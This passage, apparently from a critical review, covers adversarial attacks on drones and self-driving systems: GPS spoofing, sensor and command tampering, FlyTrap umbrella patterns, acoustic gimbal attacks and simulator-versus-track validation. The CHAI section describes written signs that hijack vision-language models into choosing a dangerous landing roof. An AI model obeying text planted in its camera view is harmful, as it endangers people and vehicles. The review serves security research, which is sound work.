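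*aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Gazebo-based system that runs more than 20 times faster than real time with the camera, LiDAR and object detector running. The system trades image resolution for speed. By default, the camera's images are only 320 by 240 pixels with a 100° field of view, so a one-metre patch 20 metres away is about 7 pixels wide. Researchers can raise the resolution, but the simulation then needs more computing power.

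The same software can run in the simulator and on a drone's onboard computer. Panerati and colleagues argue that much of the reality gap comes from faults where separate pieces of hardware and software connect. Better simulated physics alone wouldn't remove those faults. Drag and the airflow close to the ground, which particularly affects landings, are still a problem because they take a lot of computation to simulate.

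| Simulator | Images | Flight dynamics | Flight code | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirSim | Detailed | Good for multirotors | Built-in controller, can connect to PX4 | Archived, Microsoft support ended in 2022 |
| Project AirSim | Detailed, Unreal Engine 5 | Successor to AirSim's | Supports custom controllers | In use as AirSim's successor |
| Cosys-AirSim | Detailed, Unreal Engine 5, improved sensors | Based on AirSim | Based on AirSim | Research fork, in use |
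| CARLA-Air | CARLA's streets and traffic | AirSim's | AirSim's interface | Released in March 2026 |
| Gazebo with PX4 or ArduPilot | Plainer | Good for standard drones | The real autopilot's | Maintained |
| gym-pybullet-drones | Basic | Simple rigid-body physics | Usually a learned or simple controller | Open-source research tool |

Projects had to move off AirSim when its support ended. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) switched to Project AirSim to keep its system compatible and supported. Other projects built on AirSim's public code. They include Colosseum, a community version listed in *Can Aerial VLA Models Cooperate?* (2026), and Cosys-AirSim, which *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) extends to boats. According to *HERCULES* (2026), Cosys-AirSim has better sensor models than the original AirSim but still focuses on single vehicles.

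CARLA-Air is probably the most useful successor for testing attacks that involve both drones and street scenes. *CARLA-Air* (Zeng, Wen and Zhang, 2026) puts AirSim's drones into CARLA's streets within a single program, so the sensors on a drone and a car record the same objects at the same moment. Code written for either simulator should run unchanged. However, CARLA-Air uses Unreal Engine 4, while the current version of CARLA uses Unreal Engine 5.

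Gazebo is under active development, but the older Gazebo Classic reached its end of life in January 2025, so repeating a study that used Classic may take extra work.

### False satellite positions and a learned navigator

A drone that flies around obstacles needs its target's location as well as a view of what lies ahead. When the drone faces a wall, it should fly on if the target is in front of the wall and turn if the target is behind it. The depth image can be identical in both cases, so a false position can change the drone's course even when its camera works correctly.

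Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, tested GPS spoofing on a navigator trained by reinforcement learning in AirSim. Ten times a second, the navigator received a depth image and the distance and direction to the target, then chose a speed and a turn. In the first test, the attacker could supply any GPS position and searched for one that would steer the drone into an obstacle. The attack caused a collision, but the attacker needed full knowledge of the network and the drone's current depth image.

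The second test was more realistic because it limited how fast the false position could change. Jung and colleagues found the limit by running PX4 in Gazebo and gradually shifting the satellite readings. The autopilot's estimate moved about 39 metres from the true position in 35 seconds without triggering the check, a rate of about 1.1 metres a second. One figure in the paper implies a rate ten times higher, but the measured distance fits the lower rate.

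They then returned to AirSim and let the false position move 0.1 metres at each step. The obstacle was 100 metres away, and the target was 150 metres away, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. The drone hit the obstacle in both flights under attack and avoided it in both flights without one.

These are example flight paths, not success rates. A learned navigator can also crash without being attacked, so a few plotted flights can't show how much the attack raised the risk. The drone in AirSim wasn't running PX4 because the team had found the two systems difficult to connect. They applied PX4's speed limit but not the check itself, which might behave differently while the drone is turning sharply to avoid something. Even the limited attack requires the attacker to know the drone's exact position throughout, by radar or by sight.

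### ARMOR and false readings from five sensors

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a learned controller meant to keep a drone flying when one of its sensors gives false readings. Its training had two stages. First, a "teacher" network received the drone's state along with information available only in simulation, such as which sensor was under attack and how wrong its readings were. The teacher compressed this into 20 numbers, and the controller learned to fly from them. Then a "student" network learned to produce similar numbers from the last 200 time steps of the drone's own readings. Only the student and the controller would run on a real drone.

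The tests took place in gym-pybullet-drones. The table shows the share of missions completed by ARMOR and two alternatives, RARL and HRP. RARL trains a controller against a simulated adversary, and HRP combines a learned controller with a conventional one.

| Sensor under attack | Size of the false change | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 1–20 m | 40% | 82% | 87% |
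| Gyroscope | 1–90° | 32% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | 0.5–1 m/s² | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer (compass) | 10–90° | 62% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow (motion over the ground) | 0.1–0.5 m/s | 46% | 83% | 90% |

ARMOR averaged 87.4%, which the paper rounds up to 88%, against 83% for RARL. Neither crashed in these tests. ARMOR's advantage was larger against attacks it hadn't been trained on. After training only on false satellite positions, it completed 60% of missions under a gyroscope attack, and RARL completed none. After training only on gyroscope attacks, it completed 70% under false satellite positions, compared with 5% for RARL. ARMOR's success fell to between 50% and 55% when two sensors were attacked at once, possibly because the student has fewer reliable readings to work out the drone's true state from.

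A mission counted as complete if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal. Some of the false satellite positions were off by less than that, so a drone could follow the error exactly and still pass. The failures are also hard to interpret. Under attacks on the satellite receiver, ARMOR strayed from its ideal path by only about 0.1 metres on average and never crashed, yet 13% of missions failed. Some may have run out of time for reasons unrelated to the attack. Dash and colleagues report that ARMOR flies as well as a conventional controller without an attack, but they give no success rate for that case and don't say how many flights each percentage represents.

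The tests of ARMOR used one quadcopter model and no real flights. The false readings followed preset patterns, such as a steady drift or an oscillation, so the results don't show how well ARMOR would work against an adaptive attack.

### ASGARD and altered flight commands

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies attacks that change the controller's commands before they reach the drone's motors. Accurate sensor readings don't help against these attacks, which require access to the memory of the drone's computer. *ASGARD* places a small network, the monitor, between the controller and the motors. The monitor receives each command, compares it with the motion the controller intended, and passes on a corrected version. Its training follows ARMOR's teacher-and-student method and reuses some of ARMOR's code.

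ASGARD, published in September 2026, was tested in the same simulator, again with one quadcopter model and no real flights. The attacks changed the commands for pitch (forward and backward motion), roll (sideways motion), thrust (vertical motion) and gain (overall speed). The table gives the largest change in the controller's own units and the share of missions completed.

| Command under attack | Largest change | Longest attack | Plain learned controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
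|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 90 s | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | 1 | 90 s | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | 5 | 120 s | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain | 15 | 150 s | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 1 each | 60 s | 0% | 0% | 67% |

ASGARD completed an average of 95% of missions across the four single attacks, without a crash. Under the combined attack, it completed 67% and crashed in 10%; in the other 23%, the drone neither arrived nor crashed. The drop in completed missions probably understates the danger of combined attacks, because the combined attack was shorter than any of the single ones and changed pitch, thrust and gain much less.

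The comparison with ARMOR shows that a defence against false readings gives little protection against altered commands. It doesn't show that ASGARD is a better controller in general, because ARMOR has no way to repair a command between the controller and the motors.

ASGARD also handled some attacks absent from its training, though unevenly. A version trained only on gain attacks completed 96% of missions under thrust attacks but 44% under pitch attacks. Averaging the results across channels it was not trained on would hide its weakness against pitch attacks.

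Whether the defence works depends on where the attacker can interfere. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the monitor sits in read-only memory, and their tests changed commands only before the monitor received them. The monitor shortens the time available for tampering, but an attacker who could overwrite a corrected command on its way to the motors would bypass the defence.

### CHAI and written signs

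Some experimental drones choose their actions with a vision-language model, which can read text in the camera's view. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a written sign could override the model's task. A language model proposed short phrases, and a search then chose the phrase and colours that worked best across a set of images. The attacker could query the target model and knew its instructions but had no access to its internals.

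The tests covered two drone tasks and two driving tasks, using GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, both released in 2024. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

| Test | What was real | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | Nothing, still images from a simulator | GPT-4o 0%, InternVL 22% | GPT-4o 71%, InternVL 52% |
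| Finding a police car from the air | Nothing, still images from CARLA | GPT-4o 0%, InternVL 15% | GPT-4o 91%, InternVL 67% |
| Driving | Stored nuScenes photographs, with signs added digitally | GPT-4o 2%, InternVL 33% | GPT-4o 82%, InternVL 51% |
| Landing in AirSim | Nothing, closed-loop simulation | 0% | 92% |
| Small robot car | Car, camera and printed signs | GPT-4o 4%, InternVL 17% | GPT-4o 88–93%, InternVL 42–54% |

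No real drone flew in any of the tests. The only physical test used the robot car, with another vehicle blocking its path and a sign telling it to proceed. Burbano and colleagues describe this as an end-to-end test, but they scored the commands the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera. The result shows that printed signs still worked when photographed by a real camera in real lighting, but not how often the car would have driven into the obstacle.

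The AirSim test comes closest to a drone in flight. The drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the team put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying it was safe to land, and then it went to that roof in 92% of runs. The figure for GPT-4o on still images was 71%, but the dangerous roof in those images was full of people, so the comparison doesn't show that flight makes the attack stronger.

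In the driving test, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, but with one it was fooled more often than InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading of text. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to mislead in this way unless it also learns which signs to ignore.

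The wording had more effect than the colours. In the landing test on the images used to design the attack, GPT-4o chose the dangerous roof in 6% of cases when the colours were optimised but the phrase was poor. A good phrase in plain colours raised this to 26%, and optimising both raised it to 73%. The 6% result is also a partial control, because it suggests that the mere presence of a sign had little effect. The robot-car test has no such control, because the team removed the objects that carried the signs for the runs without an attack. Part of the difference could therefore come from those objects.

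## Flight tests with research and commercial drones

In a flight test, the drone has to stay in the air during the attack, and its autopilot reacts to an error within a fraction of a second. Because a crash can destroy the drone or injure people, researchers fly far fewer trials than they simulate. The two main outdoor studies made only ten flights or trials with each drone.

### Test aircraft and the limits on flying them

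| Aircraft | Usual setting | What researchers can inspect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm-sized research drone, such as the Crazyflie | Indoor arena | All the software, and the drone's exact position | Low speed, small camera images, no wind |
| Custom drone with open flight software, such as PX4 | Indoors or on a test field | All the software and its logs | May fly differently from any product |
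| Drone on sale | Outdoors | The controller's display, some flight data and the drone's movement | Closed software that an update can change |

Many indoor arenas use motion capture, in which cameras around the room track reflective markers on the drone and record its flight path to within millimetres. The drone often steers by the same measurements because satellite navigation doesn't work indoors, so tests there can miss the errors a drone would make outdoors when estimating its own position.

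Safety measures also restrict the tests. Nets protect people but confine the drone to a small space. A tether stops the drone from escaping, but its weight and pull change how the drone flies. A safety pilot can take over by remote control, but this ends the test early, as it does with cars. Outdoors, the standard US rules require small drones to stay below 400 feet (122 metres) and within the pilot's sight, which prevents most long-distance trials.

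Radio rules are stricter still, and most countries forbid transmitting false satellite signals outdoors without permission because they can mislead any nearby receiver, including those on aircraft. Other researchers can avoid this problem by using recorded flights. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a public dataset of 96 real flights, 54 of them under controlled GPS spoofing. A team at East Texas A&M University used it to test software that checks the drone's movement for signs of a false position. However, recordings can't show whether the drone could have flown home safely after an alarm, and Sharifi and colleagues list the difficulty of validating such detectors in real flight as an obstacle to using them.

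### Patches carried by another drone

A printed patch on a wall affects a drone only while the wall is in view. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed attaching the patch to a second drone, which can keep it in front of the victim's camera. They tested the idea on stored images.

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) later reported flight tests of an attack by one drone on another. The target was PULP-Frontnet, a small network made for the Crazyflie drone. It estimates a person's position from 160 by 96 pixel images, and the drone uses the estimate to follow that person. The attacking drone carried two patches, one on each side, and could turn to show either. Each patch was a white-box attack meant to make the network's estimate match a position the attacker had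 chosen.

The attacker wanted the victim to fly along a smooth curve that swung up to half a metre to either side. The table shows the victim's average distance from this curve.

| In the flight space with the victim | Mean distance from the attacker's path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A person only | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| The attacking drone only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| A person and the attacking drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

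Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the attack seems to work best with a person present because this person, who distracted the victim in the second half of the test, happened to walk in a way that reduced the error. The errors are also large for such a narrow path. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone that hovered at its centre would have had an average error of only 0.32 metres. The averages are therefore weak evidence of control, and Hanfeld and colleagues do not report how many flights they made. Their video is stronger evidence, since it shows the patch drawing the victim away from the person for part of the flight.

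In flight, the patch also caused so much drag that the attacking drone had to fly slowly, an effect that stored images can't show. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the large errors to this. The attacker's steering method also requires the positions of both drones. These are available in an arena, but an attacker outdoors would have to measure them from a distance.

Even a white-box attack can be weaker on a drone's hardware, because the small onboard processor runs a version of the network with rounded weights. In tests on images, patches designed on the full-precision network missed the attacker's chosen position by more than patches designed on the rounded network. The error was 12% larger with the best design method and four times as large with another.

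### Why a smaller box brings the drone closer

Many commercial drones can follow a person at a steady distance. The user marks the person on a screen, and a tracker draws a box around them in each new image. The drone commonly controls the distance by keeping the box at its original size, flying forward if the box shrinks and backing away if it grows.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks this rule with a printed umbrella. The person being followed opens it and points it at the drone, and the pattern makes the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella. The UC Irvine team, which includes several researchers who also tested sign attacks on production cars, presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

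As with the stop signs in the SysAdv study, an object's size in the image is its real size times the camera's focal length, divided by its distance. If the box moves from the whole person to a smaller region, the drone therefore flies forward until the region is as tall in the image as the person was at the start:

$$d_{\text{new}} = d_{\text{start}} \times \frac{s_{\text{region}}}{s_{\text{person}}}$$

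Here d is the drone's distance and s is the real height of the region or the person. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a person 1.8 metres tall stands 12 metres away, so the box is 150 pixels tall. When the person opens the umbrella, the tracker locks onto a 0.6-metre-tall figure in the pattern, and the box shrinks to 50 pixels. The drone then flies forward until the box is 150 pixels tall again, at a distance of 4 metres.

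As the drone approaches, the pattern fills more of each image and the tracker receives finer detail. If the tracker's box stays on the same figure, the drone stops at 4 metres. If the box shrinks again, to a detail 20 centimetres tall, the drone continues to 1.3 metres. The tracker might also return to the person's visible legs, and the drone would then back away. A video recorded from 12 metres contains none of these closer views, so only a closed-loop test can show how close the drone comes.

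Xie and colleagues tried to exploit this feedback with a design they call progressive distance-pulling. They rendered the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and optimised one pattern for all of them, so that the tracker would track a smaller part of the umbrella as the drone approached.

### FlyTrap on recorded video

No suitable dataset existed, so the team filmed four people in places such as grass fields, car parks and a road. In each video, a DJI Mini 4 Pro followed a person who then opened an umbrella. The dataset has 23 training videos with 11,898 frames and 25 test videos with 13,594 frames. The team used software to add the patterns to the umbrellas after filming.

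The team attacked four open-source trackers with full knowledge of each. One was MixFormer, a recent transformer-based tracker, and the others were versions of the older SiamRPN. A frame counted as a success if the box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. The final score is an average over many thresholds for size and confidence. The baseline was an umbrella with a photograph of the person being followed. The table shows the scores on six test videos with people and places that also appeared in training.

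| Tracker | Photograph of the person | FlyTrap | FlyTrap with the progressive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet version | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet version | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet version | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

Without the progressive design, the optimised pattern did slightly worse on average than an ordinary photograph. With the progressive design, the photograph was still marginally better against one tracker. The optimised pattern had a clearer advantage with new people and places. When both were new, the progressive version scored 34.0% and the photograph 12.6%.

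These scores average how much the box shrinks across frames, so they don't give the chance of pulling a drone closer. A score of about 50% could mean that the box shrinks to half the umbrella's area in every frame, which would pull a drone closer steadily. It could also mean that the box shrinks to almost nothing in half of the frames and not at all in the rest, which might make the drone lurch back and forth. The score also compares areas, but the drone's distance depends on the height of the box, and a box with a quarter of the umbrella's area is still half as tall if its proportions are unchanged.

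### A drone carried by hand

The team then had umbrellas printed and filmed them with a phone. The attack worked well up to 20 metres, and some patterns still had an effect at 30 to 40 metres.

The closed-loop test used a drone built from a Holybro X500 frame, an autopilot running PX4, a small NVIDIA computer and a depth camera. For safety and to make distances easier to measure, a person carried the drone forward along the ground, instead of flying it, until the tracker's box returned to its original size. The test was repeated from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres for each pattern.

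Xie and colleagues set three distances as criteria for success: 9 metres, within which a net gun can catch a drone; 6 metres, the range they give for the attack in *DoubleStar* (2021); and 0.5 metres, within which a person can hit a drone. The *DoubleStar* attack created false obstacles in the depth readings of a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 and two stereo cameras.

| Tracker and pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
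|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet version | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet version | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet version, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet version | 100% | 86% | 0% |

The first column is weak evidence, because every run that started 6 to 9 metres away met the criterion before the drone moved. The last column is good evidence that the progressive design works when the attacker knows the tracker. Both progressive patterns brought the drone within arm's length from every starting distance, and no other pattern did so from any distance.

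The 100% success rate came from a test in which a person carried the drone, who could move slowly and stop between images. A flying drone tilts as it accelerates, which moves the camera, and it can overshoot or lose its target. The test included the feedback between the box and the distance but left out these flight dynamics.

### Thirty flights with drones on sale

Xie and colleagues tested transfer attacks on three commercial drones, flying each one ten times. An observer walked beside the flight path and used markers on the ground to estimate how far the drone had travelled. The team combined this estimate with the drone's height to find its distance from the person.

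| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 80% |

With ten flights, a 60% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The percentages also count distances reached rather than drones caught. Xie and colleagues did catch a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knock down a HoverAir with the umbrella, but these were demonstrations, and they give no success rate for the net gun. They didn't try the 6-metre sensor attack on any of the three drones.

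The only printed pattern that worked on the commercial drones was the MixFormer pattern without the progressive design. That pattern happens to resemble a standing person. The progressive design didn't fool these drones, although it had brought the hand-carried drone within arm's length every time. On recorded video, patterns without the progressive design scored 13.1% on average against trackers they weren't designed for, compared with 4.0% for progressive ones.

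The different starting distances make it hard to compare the three drones. Under the box-size rule, a drone that starts 12 metres away comes within 0.5 metres only if its tracker locks onto a region 7.5 centimetres tall. From 2 metres, a region of 45 centimetres is enough. The starting distance alone might explain why the Mini 4 Pro avoided a crash. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on its tracking. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, points out that the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. Flights from equal starting distances would help separate these explanations.

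The evidence for how the attack works is better than in most tests of closed products. A screen recording from the Mini 4 Pro's controller shows the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5 metres a second. In ten tests with a plain black umbrella, none of the drones reacted, so hiding behind an umbrella isn't enough to cause this.

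Xie and colleagues report no flights of commercial drones that used a plain photograph of a person as a control. This control would be useful because the successful pattern looks like a small person, and such a photograph had some effect on all four open-source trackers. The reported flights show that this umbrella can pull these drones closer, but an attacker might get the same result without any optimisation.

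### Sound and a drone's camera mount

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington et al., 2026) tested a sensor attack on the same kind of person-following drone. The camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. Sound can make the gyroscope register a rotation that isn't happening. The gimbal then turns the camera to compensate, and the tracker may switch to another person nearby.

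The team first used Gazebo with PX4 to run 108 trials for each combination of five trackers and two simulated gimbals. The tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and either switched or lost its target in 93.6%. Next, they put a commercial drone on a bench and ran the five trackers on its camera's images while two people moved in front of it. In the last test, the drone hovered at about 5 metres and used its built-in tracker.

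| Physical test | Trials | Switched to the wrong person | Switched or lost the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench, sound source touching the drone | 50 | 78% | 98% |
| Bench, speaker near the drone | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| In flight, sound source attached to the drone | 10 | 60% | 80% |

Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.5% for "benchtop and in-flight" attacks, but 100 of the 110 trials took place on the bench. The success rate in flight was 80% overall and 60% for the attack's main goal. Ten flight trials are too few to show whether flying made the attack harder, especially since the bench trials didn't include the drone's own tracker.

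The attacker in the flight test also needed physical access to the drone beforehand, to attach the sound source and a motion sensor. Li and colleagues argue, based on bench tests with a speaker, that this access isn't necessary. But the speaker was only about 10 centimetres from the gimbal, so an attack without physical access still needs to be tested on a flying drone from a realistic distance.

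For safety, Li and colleagues flew a single drone at low altitude, in a confined area and under supervision. Because it hovered during the trials, the results show which person the tracker chose but not how the drone would have moved if it had followed the wrong one.

### Wind, distance, aircraft and firmware

None of these studies measured the effect of real wind on an attack. In Li and colleagues' simulation, strong gusts alone made one tracker, SORT, lose its target in 75% of trials, so outdoor studies need control flights in the same wind. Wind could also weaken an attack. In rendered tests, FlyTrap still worked when the umbrella pointed about 10° away from the drone but was much less effective at 30°, and a gust can turn an umbrella that far. In the university's announcement, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, Bell (2026) says that the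 attack can work in a variety of weather, but Xie and colleagues describe no flights that compare weather conditions.

The longest starting distance in the flights with commercial drones was 12 metres. Evidence from further away comes from phone videos and simulation. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the sound attack made trackers switch between pedestrians much less often from a height of 20 metres than from 10, mainly because the pedestrians looked smaller and the trackers lost them altogether.

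Every aircraft in these flights was a small multirotor that could hover. A fixed-wing drone can't stop at a set distance from a person, so it needs a different rule for following one. Zoom cameras could also change the result, because a drone can restore the size of the box by increasing the focal length instead of flying closer. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a 65× zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, but they tested nothing similar.

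The results may also go out of date, because a firmware update could change how a drone responds to the umbrella. Researchers would then need to test new patterns as well as the old one. Xie and colleagues finished their drone experiments before 22 December 2025 and informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to DroneXL, US regulators added foreign-made drones to a restricted list on that date, with a waiver for firmware due to last until January 2027. Outsiders can't check whether the sound attack still works on the same product, because Li and colleagues withheld the drone's name at the manufacturer's request.

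## How well simulated results match physical ones

When researchers call a simulator realistic, they may mean that its images match a real camera's, that the detector makes the same errors on simulated and real images, that the simulated vehicle moves like the real one, or that each test has the same result as its physical counterpart. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, a simulated stop sign can look real even when the simulator wrongly predicts whether a car will stop for it.

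| Comparison | Typical measure | What a good match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Images or other sensor readings | Differences between pixels or LiDAR points | Whether the detector depends on the details that still differ |
| The detector's errors | Objects missed at each distance | Whether the tracker and planner correct those errors |
| The vehicle's movement | Speed, braking, position in the lane | Whether the remaining differences change the outcome |
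| The verdict | Pass or fail in the same test | Whether the agreement holds for other roads, cars and attacks |

A poor match in one row can also be harmless in the next. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that better images can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the test result for a car with almost no time left to brake.

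### Missed failures and false alarms

Suppose a team runs the same 200 tests in a simulator and on a test track, with these invented results:

| | Car fails on the track | Car passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails in the simulator | 12 | 18 |
| Car passes in the simulator | 8 | 162 |

The simulator and the track gave the same verdict in 174 of the 200 tests (87%). But the simulator missed 8 of the 20 failures on the track (40%), an error Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. Of the 30 failures in the simulator, 18 (60%) did not happen on the track, which they call false alarms. A simulator in which the car always passed would detect no failures but would still agree with the track in 180 tests.

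Matching totals can mislead too. If the simulator had produced 20 failures, the same as the real total, they could still have occurred in different tests from the real ones.

Simulation gives false confidence when an attack fails in simulation but works on the road, and a false alarm when the reverse happens. A team that uses simulation to choose which attacks to try on a track can tolerate many false alarms, because the track tests will reveal them. It can tolerate little false confidence if it uses simulation to decide that a car needs no more testing.

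### What 235 studies compared

In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work published since 2018 on the reality gap in driving tests. They selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Among the selected studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measured it.

| Family of measures | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
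| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies reported measures from more than one family. Nine used at least three, and three used all four. A study that used two families didn't necessarily trace an image error through to a driving error, and Lambertenghi and colleagues couldn't tell from their data how many did. Only eight studies reported pass/fail results or how often the automated system disengaged, which are the measures closest to a verdict on the system.

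CARLA was the most common simulator, used in 45 studies, followed by Unity and IPG CarMaker with 16 each. KITTI was the most common dataset, used in 18 studies, followed by nuScenes with 10. Full-size vehicles appeared in 76 studies and small-scale vehicles or robots in nine, while 91 reported no physical equipment. The 89 studies that tested no driving function could show how closely a simulated scene or sensor matched a real one, but not whether a car would drive differently in simulation than in reality.

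The physical references also varied. In 55 studies, the reference's scene, sensing and control were all real. Fifty of these studies included experiments with physical vehicles or other hardware, and the other five used recordings. Another 40 studies had no reference for scene, sensing or control.

None of the 235 studies treated localization as the main part of the gap, although seven looked at position estimates in some way. This omission is a problem for research on false satellite signals and LiDAR attacks that shift a vehicle's estimated position. The mapping study also doesn't separate deliberate attacks from ordinary driving tests, so its counts describe how researchers check simulators in general.

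### One attacked sign and 20 physical drives

Shen and colleagues, who created the PASS platform, compared an attack in simulation with the same attack on a real road. They printed the ShapeShifter pattern, fixed it over a portable stop sign and placed the sign beside a closed dead-end road. A vehicle approached at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres) away while a phone on its windscreen filmed the sign. They made 20 such drives with the sign in different positions, and one drive on a simulated road of similar shape.

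They then ran the detector on both sets of images and compared its confidence that a stop sign was present, 20 times a second. The correlation between the simulated drive and the physical ones averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. All 20 correlations were statistically significant, but much weaker ones would have been too. Each drive lasted about 20 seconds and gave about 400 values, and if those values were independent, a correlation of 0.1 would be significant. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the usual test also overstates significance.

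A correlation measures whether two sets of values rise and fall together, but a constant difference between them does not affect it. Suppose the detector's confidence is 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 in four physical frames, and 0.3 lower in each matching simulated frame. The correlation is 1. At the threshold of 0.3 that Shen and colleagues used for this detector, it detects the sign in all four physical frames but only one simulated frame.

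Some of the correlation may also be unrelated to the attack. The sign grows in the image as the car approaches in both settings, and this alone could make the two confidence curves move together. Filming a clean sign on the same road would have shown how much of the correlation this explains, but Shen and colleagues report no such comparison.

The bigger problem is that the test covered only the detector, which processed the phone's footage after the drives and so had no influence on the vehicle. Nobody compared when the simulated and physical cars would have braked or where they would have stopped. In PASS, the tracker deletes a sign after 40 missed frames in a row. One extra detection midway through such a gap could turn a violation into a stop, yet hardly change a correlation over 400 frames.

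Shen and colleagues also compared their copies of the attacks with the results in the original papers. ShapeShifter worked at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle in simulation and 11 of 15 in the original tests, and the results differed at only one of the successful positions. RP2 fooled the detector in 66.4% of simulated frames and 63.5% of the original ones. These similar results are encouraging for simulated tests of the detector, but the comparison doesn't cover the rest of the car either.

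### Should a practical attack survive a change of domain?

The team's case for simulation rests partly on convenience. Simulated tests are cheaper, safer and easier to repeat than physical ones, and Shen and colleagues expect them to become more realistic because the whole industry needs them to. These are good reasons to use a simulator, though not evidence that its results are right. (SVL, the simulator they used, stopped improving when LG discontinued it.)

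They also argue that a simulator is just another environment, and that a practical attack should cope with a change of environment. This is a sensible reason to doubt an attack that works in only one simulator, but a much weaker reason to dismiss one that fails in simulation, because an attacker only needs it to work on the road. A pattern that exploits how one camera model compresses images might do nothing in a simulator without that compression, yet still threaten every car with that camera.

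The argument therefore deals with false alarms better than with false confidence. That matters for PASS, where the stop-sign attacks mostly failed. However, they failed because of the tracker, which was real software. The result would be much weaker evidence about real roads if the patterns had failed to fool the detector.

### The same tests on a small car and its simulated copy

The best evidence on whether simulated and physical tests give the same verdict comes from *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021). They drove a 1:16-scale Donkey Car around an 11-metre indoor track and built a copy of the car and track in a simulator, matching the camera's height, lens and frame rate. Three lane-keeping models, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each completed 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track.

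The distributions of the models' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed. The physical car followed a less smooth path and made more frequent corrections. Comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem accurate. Similar distributions can also hide differences at particular moments, since a car that makes the right steering movements at the wrong times produces the same overall mix of angles.

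The team then disturbed the camera images while the car was driving, using the same 19 kinds of natural corruption in both settings, each at five levels. They also tested a white-box attack that added one fixed pattern to every image to push the car left or right. A lap counted as failed if the car left the track, even briefly. Adding up their results for the three models gives the following numbers of failed laps.

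| Disturbance | Laps in each setting | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower resolution or compression | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All corruptions | 285 | 197 | 206 |
| Attack | 36 | 32 | 22 |

The totals for corruptions are close, at 69% and 72%, but the failures were more serious on the physical track. The car left the track and didn't recover in 191 physical laps, compared with 152 simulated ones. The simulator also greatly understated the effect of changes in brightness, contrast and colour. Stocco and colleagues think it probably left out details that cause real failures.

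For the attack, the results for each model are enough to fill in the two-by-two table:

| | Physical car fails | Physical car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 22 | 10 |
| Simulated car passes | 0 | 4 |

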